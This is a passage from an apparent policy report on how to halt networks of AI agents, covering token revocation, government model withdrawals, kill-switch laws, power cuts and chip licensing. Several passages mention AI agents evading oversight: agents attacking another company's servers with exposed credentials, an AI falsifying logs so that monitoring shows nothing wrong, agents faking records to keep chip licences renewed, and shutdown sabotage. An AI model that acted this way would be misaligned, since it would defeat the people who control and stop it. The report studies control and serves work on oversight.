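5. The firm deals with the tasks that the agent has already sent to others.

The firm has to cancel the right tokens. In a boycott, for example, cancelling an agent's email token would cut it off from the other boycotters, but cancelling its bank token wouldn't end the boycott.

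How quickly a service learns that a token has been revoked depends on how it checks tokens. Verifying a token without contacting the issuer is fast, but the service doesn't find out if the issuer has revoked it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation extremely hard or even impossible in that case. A service can instead ask the issuer about every request, but this adds a delay, and the service gets no answer when the issuer is offline.

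Issuers can also announce revocations themselves. The OpenID Shared Signals standard lets them tell other companies that a login is no longer valid, and *Agent Authenticator* uses it to destroy the agent's keys when the identity provider revokes access. A proposed internet standard, Global Token Revocation, would let one request cancel all of a user's tokens at a service. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists the proposal's February version as work in progress.

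Services often store the answers they receive when they check a token, so a cancelled token can still look valid. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent registries, would attach the source and time to each answer so that a service knows how old it is. Under *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a system that can't get a fresh answer refuses all high-consequence actions. This rule is sensible for a bank transfer but probably too strict for an email.

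Even when a cancellation reaches an agent, it doesn't recall tasks the agent has already sent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a job in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. Its owner cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but a worker elsewhere can still take the job from the queue and complete the reservation. Both A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, let an owner request that a task be cancelled, but an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

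The same problem occurs inside a single program. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, and none had stop controls that reliably prevented further effects. For instance, a tool running in the background could finish its action after the framework reported the run cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action launched at the same moment could go ahead during the pause. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. In more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw didn't show.

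Both papers propose a gate in front of the services that carry out the actions. The gate would refuse any action that depends on the cancelled permission, even if the agent queued it earlier. In Khan's tests, such a gate blocked every failure he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change.

Zhu and Wang would declare a permission fully revoked only when every service involved had installed such a barrier and accounted for the work it had already accepted. If a service didn't reply, the result would stay undetermined, however long the owner waited. This is the right standard for a bank, but a regulator trying to halt the purchasing network would have to accept many undetermined results. Zhu and Wang tested their method on only 17 scripted cases, without real providers.

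### Where revocation failed on the web

Websites have used revocable credentials for decades, with discouraging results. These credentials are certificates, signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site, and they are issued by companies called certificate authorities. If a thief steals a certificate's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but news of the revocation then has to reach every browser.

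For years, browsers either downloaded lists of revoked certificates or asked the issuing authority whether a certificate had been revoked. Lists go out of date. *zk-X509* (2026) notes that most authorities update theirs about every 24 hours, and that a certificate holder who supplies the list can deliberately use an old one that is still valid. When browsers asked the authority and got no answer, most loaded the page anyway, because otherwise a fault at one authority would have made many sites unreachable. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the answer. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Three years later, Yabing Liu and colleagues found that no browser checked fully by default, and that mobile browsers didn't check at all.

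Website owners were slow to revoke certificates too. In April 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed exposed the secret keys of many sites. Liang Zhang and colleagues found that three weeks later, owners had still not revoked over 87% of the vulnerable certificates.

Revoking many certificates at once also harms customers who have done nothing wrong. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert discovered that it had issued about 83,000 certificates without properly checking who controlled the domains. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke them. Some customers said they couldn't replace theirs that quickly without interrupting critical services, and one obtained a temporary restraining order against DigiCert. DigiCert gave some customers several extra days. Owners who relied on their agents would presumably resist sudden revocation too.

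The industry has since come to rely more on expiry. The maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, offers certificates that last about six days. Revocation lists have also improved, and Firefox now downloads a compressed one that covers nearly all revoked certificates. But an agent that acts every few seconds could do a lot of harm in six days, so its permissions would have to expire within minutes.

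### Twelve agents left running

Delegation makes the delay worse. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent delegates to three other agents, and each of those delegates to three more, for 13 in all. If the firm cancels only the first agent's token, the other 12 keep working until their own tokens expire.

If each agent acts once every two seconds, it can take 1,800 actions in an hour. With newly issued one-hour tokens, the 12 agents could take up to 21,600 actions before the tokens expire. With five-minute tokens, they could take up to 1,800 in total, or 150 each.

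These totals assume that no agent can renew its token after the cancellation and that no permission outlasts the one it came from. Without the second condition, the three middle agents could issue new one-hour tokens just before their own expired, and the nine agents below them could run for almost two hours. The total would then be up to 3 × 1,800 + 9 × 3,600 = 37,800 actions.

The firm could avoid most of this by making permissions lapse unless somebody renews them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design, heartbeat-bound credentials, in which the agent that delegated a permission must keep proving it is still live. When the firm stops the first agent, the proofs stop, and the permissions below it lapse in turn. The firm doesn't need a list of the 12 agents or a way to contact them, which is especially useful when no one can map the network.

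The table compares four rules for the 12 agents. The third row is based on the assumption that each agent needs a fresh proof from the top of the chain.

| Rule for each permission | Most actions after the first agent is cancelled | Renewals per hour for the 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts one hour | 21,600 | 12 |
| Lasts five minutes | 1,800 | 144 |
| Lapses after 30 seconds without a proof | 180 | 1,440 |
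| Covers 50 actions | 600 | 432 |

Permissions that expire sooner must be renewed more often, and each renewal can delay the agent's work. A fault in the renewal service would also stop every agent that relied on it, including those doing nothing wrong. OpenAI accepted the same risk with Control Room.

A limit on the number of actions holds however fast the agents work. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compared such limits with timed permissions in a simulation. In one scenario, an attacker compromised a payment agent in a three-level chain. Even when the system sent out the cancellation immediately, the agents performed about 15 unauthorised actions on average, because the message took 10 time steps to arrive. This is roughly the number expected from three agents that each act in half of the steps.

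Cancelling everything below the first agent can go too far. Suppose one of the nine agents at the bottom also arranges deliveries for a second firm. If the first firm's cancellation shuts it down completely, the second firm loses its deliveries. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose its authority only if every chain of permissions leading to it runs through the cancelled link. If G is the whole network of delegations and e is the cancelled link, the agents that should stop are

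reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which means those that some owner's permission reached before the cancellation and none reaches afterwards.

An owner can also make the opposite error and miss agents in other organisations, because the owner's system often cancels permissions only within its own organisation. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input on a common agent framework. Some agents had more than one source of authority in 13 of them, and different organisations shared agents in 8. These were test workflows, so the figures don't show how common sharing is in practice.

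Cancellation can also fail when several owners cancel at once. If both firms cancel the delivery agent at the same moment and their systems assess each cancellation separately, the agent keeps running because each system still counts the other firm's permission. Someone has to assess the cancellations together. Otherwise, a regulator that told thousands of owners to cancel at noon could leave many shared agents running.

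### What exists in late 2026

Several schemes already identify agents or limit what they may do, but most cover only one kind of interaction.

| Scheme | What it identifies | How someone can cancel | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | An agent, by its published description | Each service cancels its own credentials; the protocol can only request that a task stop | Over 100 companies backed it by mid-2025 |
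| MCP | A program that connects to a tool, usually by an OAuth token | The issuer cancels the token | Major AI companies support it |
| Web Bot Auth | The company that operates a bot | The company withdraws its key, or websites block it | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed requests since 2025 |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes | An approved agent and the card it may use | The bank cancels the agent's substitute card number | Live payments began in 2025 |

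Web Bot Auth is a method for signing web requests. A company publishes a public key on its website and signs each request its bots make, so other websites can check where the request came from. The signature usually identifies the company, not the individual agent or its user. A website that rejected OpenAI's key, for example, would turn away every ChatGPT agent, even if most of them behaved well.

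The card networks offer more precise revocation. They give the agent a substitute card number, which the bank can cancel without replacing the owner's card. Cancelling it would stop an agent that was overspending by card, but would do little about purchasing agents that pay suppliers by bank transfer.

NIST is working on guidance, though mainly for agents inside a single organisation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on how firms could identify their agents and revoke their keys. The project's first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and therefore most of a leaderless network. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens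 from misuse.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops open identity standards, is extending them to agents under the name KYA-OS (*DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, 2026). Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that at least three groups discussed agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force's recent meeting in San Francisco. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

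None of these schemes lets one party cancel the credentials of many owners' agents across all the services they use. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a means of stopping an agent at every halting site. A firm could use revocable credentials to meet that duty where its agents connect to tools.

### Unregistered agents, stolen IDs and the power to cancel

People who want to avoid an ID system can run an open-weight model on their own computer and never register. *IDs for AI Systems* argues that services can refuse or slow down agents without IDs, starting where the stakes are high. A bank could require an ID for large payments, and a telephone company could require one before connecting an agent's calls. This should work when agents need something that only a few regulated firms provide, but much less well for messages between agents, since anyone can set up a mail server. Agents that use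 their owners' passwords could also pass as people. Some owners may stay unregistered only because registration is difficult, and for them the paper suggests an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt.

Registration also has to establish who is responsible. On Moltbook, only about 7% of registered agents have a verified human owner.

A stolen ID can be worse than none, because it points investigators towards an innocent owner. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it. During their July attack, OpenAI's agents used credentials that had been left exposed online. *Agent Authenticator* keeps the key in secure hardware and numbers each use. If the number fails to rise, this suggests that someone has copied the key, and the service revokes the credential. This makes theft harder, but researchers have extracted secrets from some kinds of secure hardware. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore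 says that IDs should not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. A thief who obtained the owner's power to revoke credentials could also halt the owner's agents, much as an impostor persuaded the agent Ash to accept a shutdown order.

Identifying an agent can reveal a lot about the person it works for. Chan and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that outsiders could track an ID across services, as advertisers track people with cookies. They add in their 2025 paper that losing anonymity could hinder whistleblowing. Revocation checks can also reveal where an agent is active, because the issuer can see which service is checking the agent's token. In 2025, Let's Encrypt stopped answering similar queries about website certificates, partly to protect visitors' privacy.

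Some of the privacy loss from checking agent IDs is avoidable. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes an index of agents that lets people read an agent's details from a third party, so the agent's operator doesn't learn who asked. Very short-lived tokens also reduce the need for queries, because a service can read the expiry time instead of asking whether a token has been revoked. Neither measure stops a government from forcing a company to reveal who is behind an ID, so requiring IDs for high-stakes services is better than requiring them across the whole internet.

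The organisation that runs a registry may also be careless or abuse its position. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. They suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

Another safeguard is to have many issuers, as the web does, so that no single one can shut out everybody. Someone must still decide which issuers to trust, and on the web, browser makers do. Google lost confidence in Symantec's certificates in 2017 but took about a year and a half to phase them out because so many sites relied on them.

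Having many issuers also makes a network harder to halt. If the purchasing agents held credentials from a hundred issuers in different countries, all hundred might have to revoke them, and some could refuse. A single registry could cancel every credential in minutes, but one mistake there, or pressure from one government, could halt every firm's purchasing.

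## Government orders: withdrawing a model, shutting down systems, cutting power

A government can stop many agents without knowing who owns them, by making a model provider withdraw the model they run on. The US government came close to doing this in June 2026, though it was not trying to stop agents and did not ask for a general withdrawal.

### Two models withdrawn from everyone

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, and that only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required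 the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to a press report that Perez cites.

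The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's filters. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of this. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. The government has not published the directive or its legal basis, so this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make the model available again. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

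The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique. Perez notes that almost no law on stopping AI provides for this kind of step-by-step reopening, in which the owner must show that it has fixed the problem.

### What a halt at the provider reaches

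The withdrawal was fast and took effect in every country at once because all the users depended on one company. An agent running on a rented server in Brazil would have lost its model at the same moment as one in Ohio.

The shutdown was also indiscriminate. Anthropic said Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people, and hardly any of them could have had anything to do with the technique that worried the government. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The extra harm arose because the company couldn't separate the users the order covered from the rest. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Those controls would make a similar order less disruptive,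 but they wouldn't help with the purchasing agents, because their provider would need to know which agents had joined the boycott.

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. An agent that lost Fable could have switched to an older Claude model or a competitor's, if its program allowed it. To halt the purchasing network by cutting off its models, a government would have to get half a dozen providers, including any based abroad, to withdraw everything they offer. Millions of people who had never run a purchasing agent would also lose their AI services.

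### Models the provider cannot withdraw

Even a complete withdrawal would not stop agents that run on open-weight models, because the agents' owners already have the files. A government could order the maker to stop distributing a model and websites to remove it, which would keep new users from downloading it from those sources. It could also order owners to delete their copies, but it would have trouble checking that they had.

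In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez observes that a firm can copy a model quickly and further training can make the copy hard to recognise.

Some closed models are also beyond their developer's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model for private use, trains it further for hacking and runs it on rented machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch off the resulting agent.

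A fairly small share of agents running on open-weight models could keep the purchasing network connected. If all the providers withdrew their models and 15% of the 10,000 agents ran on open-weight ones, the 1,500 remaining agents would have 1.5 links each on average. The fragmentation model implies that about 870 of them would still form one connected group. The network would break into small groups only if the share were below 10%. This assumes that none of the other agents' owners switches to an open-weight model, though many could do so within a day.

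### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The US government had to use export controls in June because no American law on AI lets an official halt a system that is already running. An executive order signed a week earlier set up only a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, but neither law gives the recipient power to intervene.

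Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. Personal, academic and other non-commercial use would be exempt.

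Each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps, or another proportionate step, after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident: sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down; unintended system behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage; a system hiding its abilities or actions from whatever monitors it; and a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

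A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Violating the emergency provisions could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

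### Where the bill falls short

Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the June directive and the July attack, but its wording might not have authorised an order in either case. In June, nobody had reported any of the four kinds of incident, only a way around a filter. The July attack began in a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Officials could argue that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company's servers, but OpenAI could have disputed this. The exclusion matters because companies often discover dangerous behaviour during tests.

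Perez identifies other gaps. The Secretary could give orders to the company that operates the AI system, but not to the cloud companies that host agents or the services that connect them to tools. The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, even if officials saw one coming. An order would have no expiry date and would not have to state the conditions for resuming service.

For a network of agents, the most useful provision is the power to suspend a pattern of use. If officials could describe how the boycotting agents behaved, each provider could cut off every agent that behaved that way without a list of names. But a good description would be hard to write, because postponing an order for cardboard is normal. It is also doubtful that the boycott would count as an incident. It might not cause $100 million in damage, and the owners did want cheaper packaging, even if they never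 asked for a boycott.

The bill would do little about open-weight models, because a developer cannot stop a copy running on someone else's computer. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release their models, and could perhaps bring more open-weight developers within the law, but that would not give them control over those copies.

### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

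The bill's supporters include the advocacy groups AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but it doesn't show that voters agree on who should control the switch.

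Critics worry about how a shutdown would affect those who rely on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping a business running when the model it depends on becomes unavailable. The title of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), overstates the danger, but an attacker who gained control of a company's shutdown tools could disrupt all its customers at once. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when deciding what the tools must do, but it does not require customers to have a backup.

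DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The fines partly address this objection, because a company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, and a fine of $20 million a day would soon ruin it. The largest developers could afford to refuse for longer.

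In early October the bill was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and Moran was its only cosponsor. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. California's legislature did pass a bill that would have required a "full shutdown" capability, S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### Who may order a halt in Europe, Korea and Vietnam

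Other countries already have laws for stopping an AI system, but these laws differ widely in who may give the order and what has to stop. The table compares them with the American bill.

| Law | Who may order a halt | What they may halt | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14 | The person a firm assigns to oversee the system | That firm's own high-risk system | At that person's discretion |
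| EU AI Act, article 26 | Nobody; the firm using the system must act itself | Its own use of a high-risk system | When it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | European Commission | The availability of a general-purpose model | When the Commission considers it necessary |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | The technology or service of a developer, provider or user | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
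| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible state agency | An AI system | When necessary after a serious incident |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered company's system | After a covered incident |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product of this kind from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single agent or everything on a company's account by blocking the credentials the agents need. But no public authority may press the button that article 14 requires. The Act also doesn't define a safe state, which is hard to identify for an agent stopped after paying for half an order.

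Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to the purchasing agents, because the Act treats systems as high-risk mainly when firms use them in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and buying cardboard is not one of them. The remaining option is article 93, under which the Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using this power would affect everyone who used the model, as the June withdrawal did.

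Korea's law comes closest to giving officials an emergency shutdown power. Anyone who receives a request to activate an "emergency shutdown" must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so the law requires companies to use a function they don't have to build. The law also doesn't specify which agency should act. Perez doubts that such a scattered power would work in a real emergency. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

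Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, and Perez considers it the most complete national law in his survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state agency can require a suspension or recall whether or not they have failed to act. During a transitional period, officials can also step in before any incident if a system that was already running when the law took effect poses a risk of serious harm.

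All these powers work on one system, service or model at a time. If the purchasing network extended across Europe, Korea and Vietnam, three governments would have to decide separately that the boycott was serious enough. The boycott would not qualify in Korea, because it endangers nobody's life or body. Agents in the other two places could keep dealing with those in Korea, or their owners could move them to Korea.

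A court might try to act beyond its own country by giving one large company a worldwide order. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove certain search results everywhere. Two years later, the EU's top court declined to require Google to remove links worldwide under European privacy law. Courts would probably disagree in the same way about a worldwide order to a model provider.

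### How common binding stop requirements are

Perez surveyed forty laws, executive measures, technical standards and company policies to see how many contain a binding stop requirement. An instrument counted if it gave an authority the power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required companies to build in the ability to halt. He included instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI and left out those that regulate an older activity, such as traffic codes.

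Only seven of the forty qualified: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law shows how little it takes to qualify. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

Thirteen of the forty instruments are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop requirement. Counting them as one would change the proportion with such a requirement from seven in 40 to seven in 28. Perez also warns that his list is probably not exhaustive. His more important finding is that no instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI deployment runs on, which are three of the six places he identifies where it could be halted.

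A survey of AI laws also leaves out general powers that governments have used. The June directive relied on export controls, and the 2014 court orders against GameOver Zeus relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception. The count of seven therefore understates what governments can do, though they have to improvise.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

For a second survey, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. He took 1,480 incidents from between 2003 and 2026 and used 80 to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand or by his own judgment. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

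In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting the system off | 34 |
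| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

Perez also asked what could have stopped the systems that kept running. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but he judged that legal authority was missing in 506 and technical capacity in 126.

In the 35 cases involving systems that acted with little supervision, the balance was reversed, with capacity missing in 30 and authority in only five. This result looks more relevant to AI agents, but only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, too few to support a conclusion about them. Another 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

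The result for authority is also less certain than the figures suggest. Under Perez's rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms automatically counted as a legal gap, and Claude referred to that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If the real obstacle is instead that platforms can't reliably detect such content, many of these cases are technical. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen for being difficult or serious, and changed five.

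The database collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a case where an engineer notices a faulty system and switches it off before it hurts anyone. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people fail to stop AI in general. The survey is better evidence of how stops happen. Institutions were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic switches for only 32.

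At almost every point in the purchasing network, someone has some capacity to halt agents, but nobody has the authority to make all the owners, hosts and providers act together.

### An order to the infrastructure companies

Perez proposes a new emergency power to fill the legal gap. The agency that oversees an AI system could order a specified activity interrupted when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. These orders could go to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry agents' requests to their tools. Each order would have to give reasons, affect other users as little as possible, and state the conditions for resuming the activity. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could have it reviewed quickly.

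This would work better against a network of agents than a law aimed at one developer, since a few dozen hosts are easier to reach than several thousand owners. The time limit would also correct a fault in the American bill. But an order would not bind hosts abroad or cover programs running on owners' own computers.

Perez would also require everyone whose help is needed to stop an AI system to agree to a binding plan before the system goes into use. This is sensible for a hospital that buys an agent from one company and runs it on another's servers. It doesn't fit a leaderless network, because the purchasing agents' owners never planned to deploy anything together. Even if each owner had an excellent plan for stopping its own agent, there would be no plan for stopping the network.

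### Why cutting the power would be slow

If the companies refused or were unable to act, a government might try to cut off the electricity. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and legally.

They place a power cut last of six responses because it is the least precise and costs the most. The first five, in order, are monitoring, voluntary disconnection or revocation of credentials, the developer shutting down the model, the operator shutting down the data centre, and compulsory disconnection from the internet. A capable AI system might defeat several of these at once, for instance by falsifying the logs its operators read. In their scenario, the firm's hacking agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees while the firm's monitoring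 shows nothing wrong.

The researchers chose a case of moderate danger. If civilisation were threatened, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In a lesser emergency, officials would need a lawful order, and the researchers think the realistic way to get one is through the courts, which takes time.

To cut a system's power, a government would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a system could run at many sites that are smaller and less visible than those used for training. Backup power is a second obstacle. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own supplies. Some future sites may have no grid connection to cut. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) reports, using data from the research firm Cleanview, that by October 2026 developers had proposed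 more than 115 gigawatts of gas plants that would supply data centres without using the grid. Many of these plants may never open, but a grid operator could not cut the power from those that do.

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They think a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Their analysis therefore excludes most of the purchasing network, whose agents are ordinary programs that an owner can restart on another server.

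Cutting power would also do enormous damage to others. Suppose that 30 hosts run ten data centres each and that the 10,000 agents are spread evenly among them, about 33 to a data centre. To stop every agent, officials would have to black out all 300 data centres, cutting off every hospital system, shop and bank that used them. A power cut makes sense only when a dangerous system occupies one known site and little else important runs there.

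### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

If AI chips had built-in controls, a government would not need to find the building that houses them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence. A security module in each chip would check a digital key, and the chip would stop if the key was not renewed regularly. Later proposals would put the manufacturer or a regulator in charge of renewing the key.

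This is the hardware equivalent of a permission that lapses without regular proof from whoever granted it. Officials could stop the chip by not renewing its licence, without relying on a data centre to obey an order. Perez notes that the outcome would still depend on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. If the decision rests on the developer's own reports, an agent that can falsify records might get its licence renewed.

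Shorter licences allow a faster halt. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, refusing every renewal would stop the chips after 15 days on average, and the last only after 30. With hourly licences, all the chips would stop within an hour, but a million chips would need 24 million renewals a day. A fault in the licensing system could also stop AI services that hospitals or power companies use.

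Such chips would also take years to become common, and chips already in use would keep running without a licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. The think tank also wants countries with access to advanced chips to agree that all such chips should have the mechanism. Otherwise, owners could rent unlicensed chips abroad.

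Against the purchasing agents, a chip licence would be nearly as indiscriminate as a power cut. A chip in a provider's data centre may answer requests from a boycotting agent and thousands of other customers within the same minute, and the licence cannot block the agent without blocking the others. It would be more useful against agents that had a set of chips to themselves, as OpenAI's agents might have had in July. It would not stop the agents' own programs, which run on ordinary processors, or a small open-weight model on an ordinary computer.

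### Options that would affect the whole world

In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three ways governments could respond to a hostile AI system that had already spread around the world. The options were to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet, or release other AI programs to hunt the system or compete with it for computing power. He concluded that the existing tools might not work, and that using any of them globally would take a great deal of planning and coordination between countries.

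Shutting down the internet would be the surest way to stop the purchasing agents from communicating. It would also cut off their suppliers, their banks and most of the people trying to deal with the emergency. Agents with an open-weight model on the same computer could keep working on local tasks, and could write to their old contacts as soon as the connection returned. No government would shut down the internet over cardboard purchases. Even for a far more dangerous network, a shutdown would only pause the agents' communication unless someone used the time to find and remove them.

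Programs that hunt other agents might be more precise, but they would have to enter strangers' computers in many countries, which few governments could lawfully authorise. They would also have to distinguish a boycotting agent from one waiting for a better price, and their makers would need a way to stop the programs if they made mistakes.

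## Who answers for harm when the agents have many owners

Liability law determines who pays for the harm already done, which a shutdown order doesn't settle. It also affects how quickly agents are halted, because an owner who expects to pay for its agent's part in a loss has a reason to switch the agent off early.

Suppose 100 of the purchasing agents hear from one another that a supplier may soon cut its prices. Each begins checking the supplier's website every few seconds, within the limit the site sets for one customer. Together, the requests slow the ordering system so badly that other buyers give up, which costs the supplier $100,000 a day for ten days, or $1 million. Each agent sends 1% of the requests, so its share of the loss is $10,000. Checking saves its owner $300 a day.

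*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when an agent picks up strategies from thousands of others, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one person's choices. In this case, the website's logs could at least show which customers sent the requests, but the supplier still faces the difficulty that no agent broke a rule.

### Three ways to divide $1 million

Under fault liability, an owner pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused harm. An owner whose agent stayed within the website's limit has a good defence, so the supplier would probably recover nothing. The supplier would also have trouble proving causation. If the site slows down only when more than 60 agents are checking it, every owner can truthfully say that removing its agent from the 100 would have changed nothing. Courts have sometimes relaxed the causation requirement for pollution. In the early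 1900s a New York court let a landowner seek an order against some two dozen mill owners together, though each had added only a little waste to the creek.

Fault liability can also discourage owners from monitoring their agents. An owner that discovers the overload and does nothing may be negligent, while one that never checked can plead ignorance unless the law requires monitoring.
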